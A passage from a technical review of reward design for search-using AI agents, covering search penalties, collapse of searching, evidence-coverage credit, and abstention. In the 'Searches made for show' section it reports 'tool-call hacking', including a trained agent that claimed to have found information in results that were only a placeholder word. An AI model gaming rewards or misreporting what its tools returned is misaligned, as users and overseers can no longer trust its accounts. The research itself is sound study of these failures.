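SAAS splits training into two stages for this reason. The first rewards the agent only for the quality of its answers, and both its accuracy and its number of searches rise. When accuracy on held-out questions stops improving, the second stage adds the search penalty. In a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, searches then dropped from about 2.0 per question to below 1.0. Accuracy dipped slightly and recovered, and the run did not collapse.

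Without the first stage, average accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, and searches fell from 1.13 to 0.95 per question. The drop in searches can't explain a loss that large, because the full method made half as many searches as an agent trained with no penalty and lost less than a point of accuracy. More likely, the agent penalised from the start never learned to search well.

But that agent still made almost one search per question, so it didn't collapse. After the failed trial, Tang and colleagues applied the penalty only to right answers, made it depend on whether the question needed a search, and delayed its start. The experiment shows that the delay protects accuracy, but not that it prevents collapse.

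SAAS may also help by computing GRPO scores separately for attempts with the search engine switched off and attempts with it on. A right answer from an attempt that couldn't search therefore never lowers the score of an attempt that did. Tang and colleagues separated the two sets because the rewards are on different scales, and their ablations don't test how the separation affects searching.

### Charging only for right answers

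A correctness-gated penalty removes one cause of collapse, because groups of failed attempts no longer push the agent to search less. But gating isn't enough to prevent collapse, since the 27-billion-parameter model still collapsed in the OTC-PO rerun, where the reward was gated. On easy questions, where every attempt is right, the search-free attempts still score best. Once the agent has stopped searching, the gated reward also gives it no signal on hard questions.

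IKEA's small reward for searching before a wrong answer fills part of that gap, but only if at least one attempt still searches.

### Making sure that some attempt searches

In CARE-PO, Ye and colleagues add to each group an attempt that is already known to succeed. They take it from the transcripts they used to build their training tasks, and it uses 7 to 12 calls where 3 to 5 should be enough. They score it like any other attempt, except that a negative score counts as zero, so the model never learns to avoid it.

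Suppose all eight of the model's own attempts make no calls and fail, so each earns 0. The added attempt makes ten calls on a task that should need four, and earns about 0.55. The eight failures then score −0.35 each, and the added attempt scores +2.83. The model would have learned nothing from the eight failures alone, but with the added attempt, training pushes it away from guessing and towards a worked example of searching. When the model's own attempts succeed with fewer calls, the added attempt scores below them and has no direct effect.

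The added attempt still affects the average, though. If all eight attempts were right without a search, each would earn 1, and adding an attempt that earns 0.55 would raise their scores from zero to +0.35. The remedy therefore strengthens the habit of not searching on questions the model can answer from memory. This should matter little in CARE-PO, whose training tasks were chosen to need retrieval, but it could matter with ordinary question sets.

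In the last fifth of CARE-PO's training, the 27-billion-parameter model made no calls in only 0.28% of its attempts, compared with 1.42% at 9 billion parameters and 2.22% at 4 billion. In the 1,000-step run, the largest model levelled off at about three calls per attempt, and its success rate held steady. Ye and colleagues ran no experiment that removed only the added attempt. CARE-PO also gives credit for evidence and sets a fixed reference number of calls for each task, and either could have prevented the collapse. Their ablations can't show which feature did, because they were run at 9 billion parameters, where OTC-PO hadn't collapsed either.

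Resampling is another way to put searches into the group. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) takes an attempt that used a tool, keeps its text up to the point where the tool call begins, and generates new continuations from there, so every continuation has to make a call. If only one attempt in ten uses a tool, the model can't learn anything about successful calls from nine tenths of ordinary samples, so resampling makes better use of the same amount of sampling. But it needs a tool-using attempt to start from, so it would have to begin before the agent stops making calls.

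Li, Gao and colleagues instead made their video agent's questions harder to guess from the frames in view by blurring some clips, removing the history from others and cutting some actions short. They also rewarded a tool call if the evidence it returned made the right answer more probable. Their agent continued to use all three tools, while agents trained with standard rewards dropped some or all of them. The altered clips raise the share of hard questions in the earlier calculation, which makes using tools more worthwhile.

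### Scoring accuracy and economy separately

*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to adding accuracy and economy into one reward before GRPO rescales it. The paper argues that a large penalty then suppresses calls the agent needs, while a small one has almost no effect because the reward differences between right and wrong answers are much larger. The claim about small penalties holds only for groups that contain both right and wrong answers, since GRPO magnifies even a tiny penalty when every attempt is right.

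Their method, HDPO, gives each attempt two scores. The accuracy score is the ordinary GRPO score. The efficiency score starts from a reward of 1/(*T* + 1) for a right answer with *T* tool calls, which is compared only with the rewards of the other right answers. The efficiency score is zero if fewer than two attempts are right. Training combines the two scores, with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.15 on efficiency.

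In the fragrance example, attempt A answers correctly after one search and attempt B after six. Both score +1 for accuracy, but A scores +1 for efficiency and B scores −1, so their weighted totals are 1.15 and 0.85. Under a gated penalty of 0.1 per search, B scored only +0.20. HDPO still scores the shorter route higher, but B keeps most of the credit for getting the answer right.

The separation matters more on easy questions. If four attempts are right and only one searches, the one that searches scores −1.73 under a single mixed reward and −0.26 under HDPO. Under the same assumptions as before, easy questions would have to make up about three quarters of the total before HDPO pushed the agent away from searching, compared with a third under the mixed reward. When every attempt in a group is wrong and none searches, they all still score zero, so HDPO makes collapse less likely but does not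 help an agent recover from it.

Yan and colleagues also removed every training question that the model answered correctly in all eight attempts or in none. This initially removes most of the groups that favour not searching, although some of the remaining questions will become easy as the model improves.

Metis, an 8-billion-parameter model that works with images and can run code, search for text and search for images, was trained with HDPO. Tool use reportedly fell from 98% with plain GRPO to 2%, while accuracy rose by 1.1 to 3.1 points on five test sets. Raising the efficiency weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five, by up to 3.7 points, so the weight still needs tuning. The experiments compared HDPO only with plain GRPO, not with a mixed reward that penalises calls, so the gain might come from the penalty and not from the separate scores.

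Metis's call rate of 2% would look like collapse if accuracy had fallen, but it may be right for the main test sets. They cover visual detail, charts and mathematics, where the model can often answer from the image or by reasoning. About a third of the training questions involved searching, but none of these test sets consists mainly of questions about facts the model lacks, like the fragrance question. The results therefore give little evidence about whether Metis would still search when it needed to.

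## What happens when evidence earns credit and searches cost it?

A wrong answer usually earns nothing, however well the agent searched. Some researchers therefore give extra credit for evidence coverage, the share of the necessary facts or documents that the agent retrieved. An agent that finds half of what it needs and then answers wrongly still earns something, so in training it scores higher than an agent that guessed wrongly without searching.

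On hard questions, agents that find the key evidence are far more likely to answer correctly. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* examined 366 questions on which some agents had retrieved the key evidence and others had not. Agents that had retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. But rewarding agents for finding evidence also encourages them to search, so most methods add a penalty for searching. Whether a search then increases an agent's total reward depends on how many facts the question requires.

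### The break-even chance

Suppose full coverage earns a credit *w*, spread evenly over the *K* facts that a question needs, and each search costs *a*. One new fact earns *w*/*K*. If a search has a chance *q* of finding a new fact, it pays for itself only if

$$q > \frac{aK}{w}$$

The table uses *w* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.05.

| Facts needed | Credit per fact | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10% |
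| 2 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 100% |

On a question that needs five facts, a search must find a new fact half the time to break even. On a question that needs ten, it must find one every time. The same charge per search therefore discourages searching most on broad questions, which need the most searches.

The reward for a correct answer lowers this threshold. Suppose the agent can only be right if it has every fact, and a right answer earns 1. Finding all the facts takes *K*/*q* searches on average, for a total penalty of *aK*/*q* and a total reward of 1 + *w*. Searching for all of them is then worthwhile if *q* is above 17% for five facts or 33% for ten. But an agent early in training rarely reaches a right answer, so it earns mostly evidence credit, and the stricter threshold in the table is closer to the one that applies.

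Here are the four attempts at the fragrance question again. Answering it requires two facts, the singer's identity and her birthplace. We assume that attempt C retrieved only the singer's identity.

| Attempt | Searches | Answer | Facts retrieved | Reward with credit only | Reward with credit and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Right | 1 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| B | 6 | Right | 2 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
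| C | 2 | Wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| D | 0 | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attempt C now earns more than attempt D, which guessed Houston, and this is the purpose of the credit. But A and B earn the same, although B made five more searches. A got no credit for remembering that Spears sells "Curious", while B looked it up and got 0.25, which exactly offset the penalty for its extra searches. Without the search penalty, B would earn more than A. A reward for coverage encourages an agent to look up things it already knows, unless the reward also accounts for what the model could have answered without searching.

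### Credit without a price

If searches carry no penalty, the break-even chance is zero, and any search that might find a new fact is worth making. Jiang, Li and Li (2026), in *MemRetriever*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search a store of past conversations. For each search, the model receives a reward equal to the rise in coverage minus a small penalty per query. They added the penalty because they expected the model to make many unnecessary searches without it.

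Jiang and colleagues saw a related failure in the step where the agent decides which retrieved snippets to keep. They first scored the kept snippets by how similar their text was to the needed evidence. The model kept more and more snippets that looked relevant but lacked the key facts, and its reward rose while its answers got no better. They then counted only snippets that contained a needed fact. The model started discarding useful evidence along with the rest, so they added a penalty of 0.6 for each needed fact lost, against a bonus of 0.1 for each redundant snippet removed.

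One simple safeguard is to credit each fact only the first time the agent finds it, as *EG-GRPO* (2026) does. This caps the total credit, but an agent that has found nine of ten facts still has no reason to stop searching for the last one.

Rewarding an agent for finding evidence can help it find more without helping it use that evidence better. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compared an agent trained on outcomes alone with one that also earned credit for the evidence each query found. On 1,200 synthetic questions, the agent with credit found no evidence for 551, compared with 616 for the other agent, and complete evidence for 167, compared with 142. At the same level of evidence coverage, it did not consistently answer better. The gains in coverage were also small, and each agent found no evidence for about half the questions.

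The case for free searches is stronger when the agent barely searches. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with 144 attempts per update, compared with 3,072 in a well-funded run of the same kind. With so few attempts, hardly any found the evidence, and the agents ended up answering from memory. Three existing methods, none of which charges per search, left the 1.5-billion-parameter model making between 0 and 1.11 searches per question.

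Han and colleagues' own method bases half of the reward on coverage and doesn't penalize searches that find nothing while evidence is still missing. If no attempt in a group earns the full reward, it takes the most promising attempt, cuts it off after the last search that found something new, and lets the model try again from there. It also shows the model four worked examples early in training. The resulting agent made 3.13 searches per question and got 22.6% right on six multi-hop test sets, compared with 11.9% for the best of the three other methods. The worked examples contributed to this gain, so it can't be attributed to the coverage credit alone.

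For long research tasks, credit may help an agent find evidence sooner without greatly changing how much it finds. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trains agents to write reports and ties the credit to the criteria used to grade those reports. On the paper's own measure of evidence gathered, its agent scored 2.94 after six turns, while a plain GRPO agent scored 2.83 after eight. By the twelfth turn, the plain agent had gathered slightly more.

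### Charging for repeats: StepSearch

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, reward each search separately. They built a training set from MuSiQue that lists the documents each question needs. The reward for a search has two parts:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(c_i - m_i,\,0) \;-\; \frac{\text{passages returned before}}{\text{passages returned now}}$$

The first part, the information gain, gives a search credit only where it finds a closer match to a needed document than earlier searches did. For each of the *n* needed documents, *c*ᵢ is the highest similarity between that document and any passage from this search, and *m*ᵢ is the highest similarity from earlier searches. The second part, the redundancy penalty, is the share of the returned passages that the agent had already seen.

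The fragrance question needs two documents, and each search in the three-search attempt returns three passages. For illustration, a match has a similarity of 0.8 and everything else has 0.

1. The first search finds the fragrance article and earns 0.40.
2. The second finds the article on Spears, which is worth another 0.40, but one of its three passages came up in the first search. The penalty is 0.33 and the reward is 0.07.
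3. The third looks up the location of McComb and returns three new passages of no use. It earns 0.

A pointless search is not penalized if its results are new, while a useful search can lose most of its reward for returning one repeated passage. The penalty is also larger relative to the reward on broad questions. If a question needs four documents, finding one of them perfectly earns 0.25, which is less than the penalty for one repeated passage.

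The answer also earns nothing unless the agent has searched at least once, so a StepSearch agent can't learn to answer from memory.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained agents with each part of the step reward removed. The table gives exact-match accuracy, averaged here over their four multi-hop test sets. The 7-billion-parameter agents also earned a reward for queries that resembled the reference queries.

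| Step reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 32.4% |
| Redundancy penalty only | 19.0% | 34.0% |
| Information gain only | 29.8% | 31.5% |
| Both | 30.0% | 36.2% |

The effect of the step rewards depended on model size. For the smaller model, credit for new information produced nearly all the improvement, and the penalty added almost nothing. For the larger one, credit alone was slightly worse than no step reward, the penalty alone helped a little, and the two together helped most. The low score for credit alone comes mostly from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where that agent got 30.0%, compared with 36.0% without any step reward, so a single weak result may account for it. A plausible explanation is that a small model needs to learn to search at all, while a larger one already searches and gains more from not repeating itself.

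StepSearch's advantage over Search-R1 also depends on model size. The paper's headline gains of 5.7 to 15.2 points are for the 3-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning. With instruction tuning, the gains at that size are 2.7 to 10.4 points. At 7 billion parameters without instruction tuning, StepSearch was 1.0 to 3.7 points ahead on three test sets and 5.2 points behind on HotpotQA, which was part of Search-R1's training data but not StepSearch's.

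### Discounting the whole attempt: InForage

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, borrow from information foraging theory, a psychological account of how people weigh the value of a source of information against the effort of exploring it. Their method, InForage, scores each attempt once, at the end:

$$R = 0.95^{\max(0,\,T-2)}\,(\text{outcome} + 0.2 \times \text{coverage})$$

*T* is the number of steps, including the answer. The first search therefore has no penalty, and each later one takes 5% off the whole reward.

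Because the discount is a percentage, it suits broad questions better than a flat penalty per search does. In an attempt that will fail anyway, another search raises the expected reward if its chance of finding a new document is above about 5% times the number already found, regardless of how many the question needs. With four documents found, the threshold is 21%, whether the question needs five or ten.

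The discount has a different weakness, which is that a checked answer earns about the same as a lucky guess. One of Qian and Liu's test questions asks for the tennis player with more than ten major titles who did well at a recent Florida tournament and reached a ranking milestone. Their agent correctly named Novak Djokovic after four searches, two of them to identify the tournament and find who had recently won there. If those searches found everything, the attempt would earn 0.857 × 1.2 = 1.03. An agent that guessed Djokovic without searching would earn 1.00. If each search finds one of four needed documents, an agent that stops after the first and guesses right would earn 1.05. Skipping the first search never increases the reward.

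The 3-billion-parameter InForage agent averaged 41.0% on eight test sets, compared with 35.6% for Search-R1. Training on worked examples and on Qian and Liu's own questions contributed to the gain. The credit for coverage and the discount applied only to those questions, because the other training sets don't record the intermediate reasoning.

Removing the credit lowered accuracy on every test set. Removing the discount did too, except on Qian and Liu's own test set, where each question combines at least four pieces of evidence. They take this to mean that the right balance between economy and completeness depends on the task. The result also fits the break-even calculation, since a penalty for length does the most harm on questions that need many facts.

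### A budget for each task: CARE-PO

Dividing the price by the number of facts would remove the bias against broad questions. Ye and colleagues do something close to this in CARE-PO. Before training, they give each task a reference budget *B*, an estimate of how many calls it needs. They then charge for calls as a share of that budget, so one call uses a third of a budget of three and a tenth of a budget of ten.

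To set the budget, a judge model reduces a successful attempt at the task to the shortest chain of steps that still supports the answer. The length of the chain is the budget, and the facts that the chain had to retrieve form a checklist. A second prompt tells a model to presume that the budget is too low and to send it back if the chain has gaps. The policy plays no part in setting the budget, so the budget doesn't shrink as the agent's attempts get shorter, whereas OTC-PO's reference number of searches can.

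Ye and colleagues started with about 64,000 attempts and kept only tasks with at least two facts on the checklist, a budget of at least one call per fact, and an original attempt at least twice as long as the budget. Of the 1,825 tasks that passed, they trained on 300, which have budgets of 3 to 5 calls and checklists of two or three facts.

The reward multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor:

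$$R = \big[c + (1-c)\,b\,\text{Cov}\big]\times\big[1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)\big]$$

$$u = \frac{\text{calls charged}}{B} + (1 - \text{Cov})$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Cov is the share of the checklist that appears in the agent's search results. A right answer is worth 1, and a wrong one earns partial credit of up to *b*. The cost *u* is the missing share of the evidence plus the share of the budget used, where an exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice. Since tanh ranges from −1 to 1, the efficiency factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and it equals 1 when *u* is 1.

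The constants γ and *b* depend on an effort setting. Some training prompts set low effort and include an instruction to prefer fewer calls, while others set high effort and allow extra calls. γ is 1.5 at low effort and 1/1.5 at high effort, so near the budget the penalty for a call is 2.25 times as large at low effort. The constant *b*, which controls partial credit, is 0.30 at high effort and smaller at low effort. One model learns both settings, and the user chooses between them with a tag in the prompt.

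The table works through a task with a budget of four calls and three facts on the checklist.

| Attempt | Cost *u* | Reward, low effort | Reward, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 3 calls, all three facts | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| Right, 10 calls with 2 exact repeats, all three facts | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Right, no calls (lucky guess) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, 5 calls, two of the facts | 1.58 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
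| Wrong, no calls | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Without the missing-evidence term, the lucky guess would have zero cost and earn the highest reward in the table. With it, the guess earns the same as an attempt that used exactly its budget and found everything. The guess still earns about twice as much as the wasteful success, so the reward discourages guessing only compared with frugal searching. The wrong attempt with two facts earns a little, but it can never earn more than a right one, because partial credit is at most 0.45 and a right answer earns at least 0.5.

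If the agent would answer correctly anyway, another call adds 1/*B* to the cost and removes 1/*K* if it finds a new fact. The call is worth making if its chance of finding one is above the break-even point of *K*/*B*. That point is 75% both for three facts with a budget of four and for six facts with a budget of eight, so broad tasks are no longer at a disadvantage. Ye and colleagues require the budget to be at least as large as the checklist, which keeps the break-even point from going above 100%.

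An agent that already knows the answer still gets a higher reward for looking up the three facts (1.08 or 1.18) than for answering at once (1.00). This suits CARE-PO's training tasks, which need retrieval, but it doesn't train an agent to rely on what it knows.

### Fewer calls on GAIA

The table gives the share of GAIA tasks solved, with calls per task in brackets. Each figure is an average of three runs. The OTC-PO result for the 27-billion-parameter model comes from before its collapse.

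| Agent | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.5% (8.27) | 40.2% (8.26) | 51.3% (10.66) |
| OTC-PO | 28.1% (4.14) | 40.6% (5.01) | 52.1% (5.57) |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 31.9% (5.01) | 39.8% (3.42) | 57.4% (5.20) |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 31.9% (7.60) | 43.8% (4.44) | 54.7% (6.12) |

In five of the six CARE-PO results, the agent solved more tasks with fewer calls than before training. In the sixth, the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort solved about as many tasks with 59% fewer calls. Ye and colleagues tested on the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, so the 3.6-point gain at 9 billion parameters means six more questions solved.

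The effort setting reliably changed the number of calls, but high effort raised the success rate only for the 9-billion-parameter model. With the 4-billion model, high effort led to 50% more calls than low effort and the same success rate, and with the 27-billion model it led to a lower success rate. Users who choose high effort for a hard problem may get a longer search without a better answer.

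Most of the savings came from fewer attempts reaching the limit of 20 calls. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model reached the limit in 15.6% of its attempts and almost always failed when it did. After training, it reached the limit in only 1.4% of attempts at low effort, and this drop accounts for 58.5% of the reduction in calls. On one task, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model found the right clinical trial with its first search and opened the page with its second call. It then made 13 more calls, seven of them repeated searches for the same trial identifier. The trained agent answered correctly with three calls at low effort and seven at high effort, using the extra four for checks.

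Correct attempts also became shorter. On the 37 questions that the 9-billion-parameter model got right in every run, both before training and at low effort, the number of calls fell by 57.5%. Each result stays in the context, so making fewer calls also reduced the text the model had to process, by 67% over the whole test.

A judge model labelled 21% of the calls that disappeared as necessary, or about one per question. It labelled 58% as repeats and 20% as bringing no new information. The trained agent also adjusted less to the difficulty of the task. For every ten extra calls that the untrained model made on a harder question, the low-effort agent made about two extra.

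### Losses on shorter questions

Making fewer calls hurt more on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, where most questions need only two steps and there are fewer calls to cut. Ye and colleagues used none of these questions in training. The trained 9-billion-parameter agent did worse than the untrained model on all four test sets at both effort settings. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its success rate fell from 75.8% before training to 70.4% at high effort and 63.2% at low effort.

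On Bamboogle, the low-effort agent made 0.50 calls per question, so it must have answered at least half of these two-step questions without searching. The paper's combined score for answering correctly and making few searches implies that it got 43% right, compared with 61% at high effort, with 1.20 calls per question. OTC-PO had the best combined score of the methods at 9 billion parameters on all four test sets.

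The other two sizes did better. With 27 billion parameters, the success rates were not significantly different from the untrained model's. With 4 billion, the high-effort agent improved significantly on three of the four test sets. Ye and colleagues point out that training had reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's calls the most. At low effort, it made 23% of its original number of calls, compared with 35% at 27 billion and 48% at 4 billion. The training tasks may also have contributed to the 9-billion-parameter model's worse results. The original attempt at every task used at least seven calls, so the agents never practised on a question where two calls were enough.

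### Which parts of CARE-PO matter

The effort tags alone have little effect. When Ye and colleagues gave them to the untrained 9-billion-parameter model, it made 7.01 calls at low effort and 7.77 at high effort, down from 8.26 without them. Its success rate also fell by 3.2 percentage points at low effort. Another version of the agent was trained with both tags but the same penalty per call. It made 4.07 calls and solved 39.2% of the tasks at low effort, compared with 4.91 calls and 40.6% at high effort, so most of the advantage of high effort disappeared. The smaller penalty and larger partial credit at high effort seem to teach the agent to use its extra calls better, though the difference in success is only about five questions.

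A further test removed the missing-evidence term from the cost but kept the partial credit. The success rate hardly changed (39.6% against 39.8%), but the average number of calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00. The extra calls were all in wrong attempts, which went from an average of 3.97 calls to 4.90, while right attempts stayed at 2.61. In right attempts, the agent has usually gathered the evidence already, so the term adds little to the cost.

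This result is odd because the term was meant to stop agents from earning credit for calls they should have made, so one might expect removing it to lead to more guessing and fewer calls. Perhaps the agent learned to look for the listed facts more directly when it was penalized for missing them. No test removed the partial credit.

### Searches made for show

Coverage rewards depend on whether the evidence appeared in the search results, not on whether the agent used it. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes "tool-call hacking," in which an agent makes calls that satisfy the reward but doesn't base its reasoning on the results.

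Ma, Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with rewards for the right format and the right answer, and gave it several sources, including a web search engine and a tool for reading whole pages. The agent used the search engine for 94.6% of its calls and the page reader for 3.2%. They treat this as a symptom of reward hacking, although search snippets may simply be enough for short questions. In a more direct test, they replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content", and the agent wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next step. They print one such case and describe it as typical, but don't report how often this happened.

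In their own method, the agent must begin each step after a search by stating whether the results were helpful and, if so, which passages it is relying on. The reward is the average of three parts:

- The first is 1 if the statement is well formed and consistent and −1 if it isn't.
- The second tests whether the statement depends on the results. If the agent called them helpful, a program swaps the cited passages for unrelated text, and the agent earns more the further its probability of saying "yes" falls. If it called them unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage, and the probability should rise.
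- The third starts mainly as a score for how well the cited passages support the answer and shifts towards whether the answer is right as the agent improves.

The agent beat the baseline with the same tools on all seven usual test sets, by 4 to 11 points as scored by a judge model. Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered its score less. On a set of biomedical questions, its score fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, while the score of an agent trained without these rewards fell from 38.9% to 31.8%.

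The method trains an agent to report honestly whether a search helped, but its reward still favors unnecessary searches. Late in training, a right answer from memory scores 0 on the first two parts of the reward and 1 on the third, for an average of 0.33. If the agent instead makes one pointless search, honestly reports that the results were unhelpful, and gives the same answer, it also scores 1 on the first part. Its average is then at least 0.67, as long as the second part isn't negative.

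Other rewards have the same bias. *SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.1 to the answer reward if the agent searched at all, whatever the search found. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) credits only new facts and penalizes repeated searches, but it sets the final reward to zero if the agent answers before storing any facts, even if it answers correctly from memory.

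*Search-G1* (2026) comes closest to combining the two concerns. When the agent searches and answers correctly, the method multiplies a measure of how much the answer relied on the evidence by a measure of how far the model was from being able to answer alone. A search therefore earns little if the agent doesn't use the evidence or already knew the answer. A correct answer without a search earns more the better the model knows the subject, and the method updates its estimate of that knowledge during training. The first search carries no penalty, and making two or more carries a single fixed penalty, so after a second search the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid a third or fourth.

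## Does charging for searches lead to guessing and false confidence?

Counting right answers and searches doesn't show whether an agent guesses or abstains by saying "I don't know" when it has no good answer. If it guesses, it may also misjudge how likely the guess is to be right.

The model that answered Houston to the fragrance question was wrong. If it had added that it was 95% sure, its confidence would have been wrong too, but saying it was 10% sure would have given the user a reason to check the answer.

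Accuracy is the share of all questions that the agent gets right. Calibration is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated agent says it is 70% sure of each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should be right. Researchers often judge abstention by precision, the share of right answers among the questions the agent answered. An agent that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong has an accuracy and a precision of 50%. If it abstains on 20 of the questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy stays at 50% and its precision rises to 62.5%. If it abstains on 20 questions at random, its accuracy falls to about 40% and its precision stays at about 50%.

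### Why guessing pays

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of guessing the answer to a hard question, and one search has a 10% chance of finding it. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The table gives the expected reward for four strategies, with and without a flat penalty of 0.1 per search and a reward *r* of 0.5 for abstaining.

| What the agent does | No price, *r* = 0 | Price 0.1, *r* = 0 | No price, *r* = 0.5 | Price 0.1, *r* = 0.5 |
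|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at once | 0.10 | **0.10** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Searches, and guesses if that fails | **0.19** | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Searches, and abstains if that fails | 0.10 | 0 | **0.55** | 0.45 |
| Abstains at once | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

In the first two columns, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right is better than abstaining. Without a charge for searches, the agent should search before it guesses. With the charge, searching loses more reward than it gains, so the best choice is to guess without searching.

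If abstaining earns a reward of *r*, the agent should instead abstain whenever its chance of being right is below *r*. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces this rule to a 1970 result by Chow on when a classifier should decline to answer. Penalising wrong answers can also make abstaining the better choice. *TIAR* (2026) calculates that if a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, the agent should abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%.

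But the abstention reward doesn't restore the searches that the price discouraged. Under a flat price *a*, an agent that would otherwise abstain should search only if *q*(1 − *r*) > *a*, where *q* is the probability that the search succeeds. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1, the search needs a 20% chance of success. If the agent would otherwise guess, with a 10% chance of being right, the search needs only an 11% chance. So the abstention reward replaces guesses with "I don't know", but also makes the agent give up on some questions that a search would have answered.

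Deducting reward for searches only when the answer is right creates a different problem. Searching doesn't lower the agent's reward if it then abstains, so it keeps searching. But at 0.1 per search, a right answer after four searches earns only 0.6. If abstaining earns 0.5, the agent should then answer only if it is at least 83% sure, compared with 50% before it searched. Under OTC-PO's formula, a right answer after four searches earns 0.50, so the agent would gain nothing by answering even if it were certain.

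There is some evidence that penalising searches, with no other incentive, leads agents to make unsupported errors. In the HiPRAG ablation, penalising only unnecessary searches raised the error rate of steps without a search. IKEA gives a small reward for searching before a wrong answer, which discourages blind guesses but gives the agent no reason to admit that it doesn't know.

### Telling the model the stakes

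A simpler approach would be to state the payoffs in the prompt and let the model work out when to abstain. *I-CALM* (2026) tried this with GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The payoffs were 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so the model should have answered only if it was at least 70% sure, but 41.8% of its answers were wrong. When the penalty for a wrong answer rose to 100, it should have answered only if it was more than 99% sure, but 42.5% of its answers were still wrong.

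Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 lowered the error rate to 28.5%, but the model still answered some questions when it should have abstained on all of them at that payoff. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that raising the stated reward for abstaining barely changed how often open models abstained. It also cites work in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. Models seem to respond to whether a prompt allows or rewards abstention, but very little to the size of the payoffs, which is a reason to build the payoffs into training.

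### Searching for answers that don't exist

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions ask about something nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Xie and colleagues paired them with answerable questions of similar wording and length so that a model couldn't tell the two kinds apart by style.

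The study tested nine general-purpose models, ranging from 3 billion parameters to far more, with and without a search engine. With search, the models could make up to ten searches per question without penalty. Another model judged whether each reply was right or, for unanswerable questions, whether it abstained. These judgments matched human labels 84% of the time.

| Average over nine models | Without search | With search |
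|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response, in tokens | 382 | 765 |

Much of the average loss in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, and one of them improved slightly. Searching clearly helped with answerable questions and, for most models, did only modest harm on unanswerable ones.

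The cost measure, Tokens Per Correctness, adds up the tokens the model generates, a quarter of the tokens it takes in, and 500 for each search, then divides the total by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. A reply with one search, 1,000 input tokens and 200 generated tokens adds up to 200 + 250 + 500 = 950. If all of an agent's replies have this total and half are correct, its score is 1,900 per correct response. Unlike the number of right answers per call, this measure still works for an agent that never searches. An agent also gets a better score when a correct "I don't know" saves ten pointless searches.

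Xie and colleagues then varied the number of search rounds allowed to OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped rising after about seven rounds, while its abstention rate fell steadily and its cost kept rising. For most models, the most expensive outcome was answering an unanswerable question, because they searched repeatedly before answering.

Abstention also depended on which documents the models retrieved. When all the relevant documents suggested that a question had no answer, the models abstained on about nine in ten questions or more. When all of them seemed to support an answer, the models abstained on fewer than one in five. But documents suggesting that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for these questions, since people seldom write articles about unanswered questions. Adding such documents to the collection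 raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because they ranked too low in the results. Changing the prompts for six of the models worked better. Telling them that they could abstain, showing them examples or adding a step to check whether the question was answerable raised abstention by 11.5 points on average, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points.

Charging for each search discourages useless searches on unanswerable questions, but it doesn't encourage the agent to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Every attempt at such a question fails under an outcome reward, so a flat charge per search gives the highest reward to the attempt with the fewest searches, whether it ended in "I don't know" or an invented name.

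### Training an agent to say "I don't know"

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes agents abstain less. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared an untrained 7-billion-parameter model with the same model after training with ReSearch's reward for correct answers. They asked both the same 80 multi-hop questions and told them to say "I don't know" if they couldn't find the answer. The untrained model abstained on 15 questions and the trained one on about 3. Accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, rose only from 51% to 53%.

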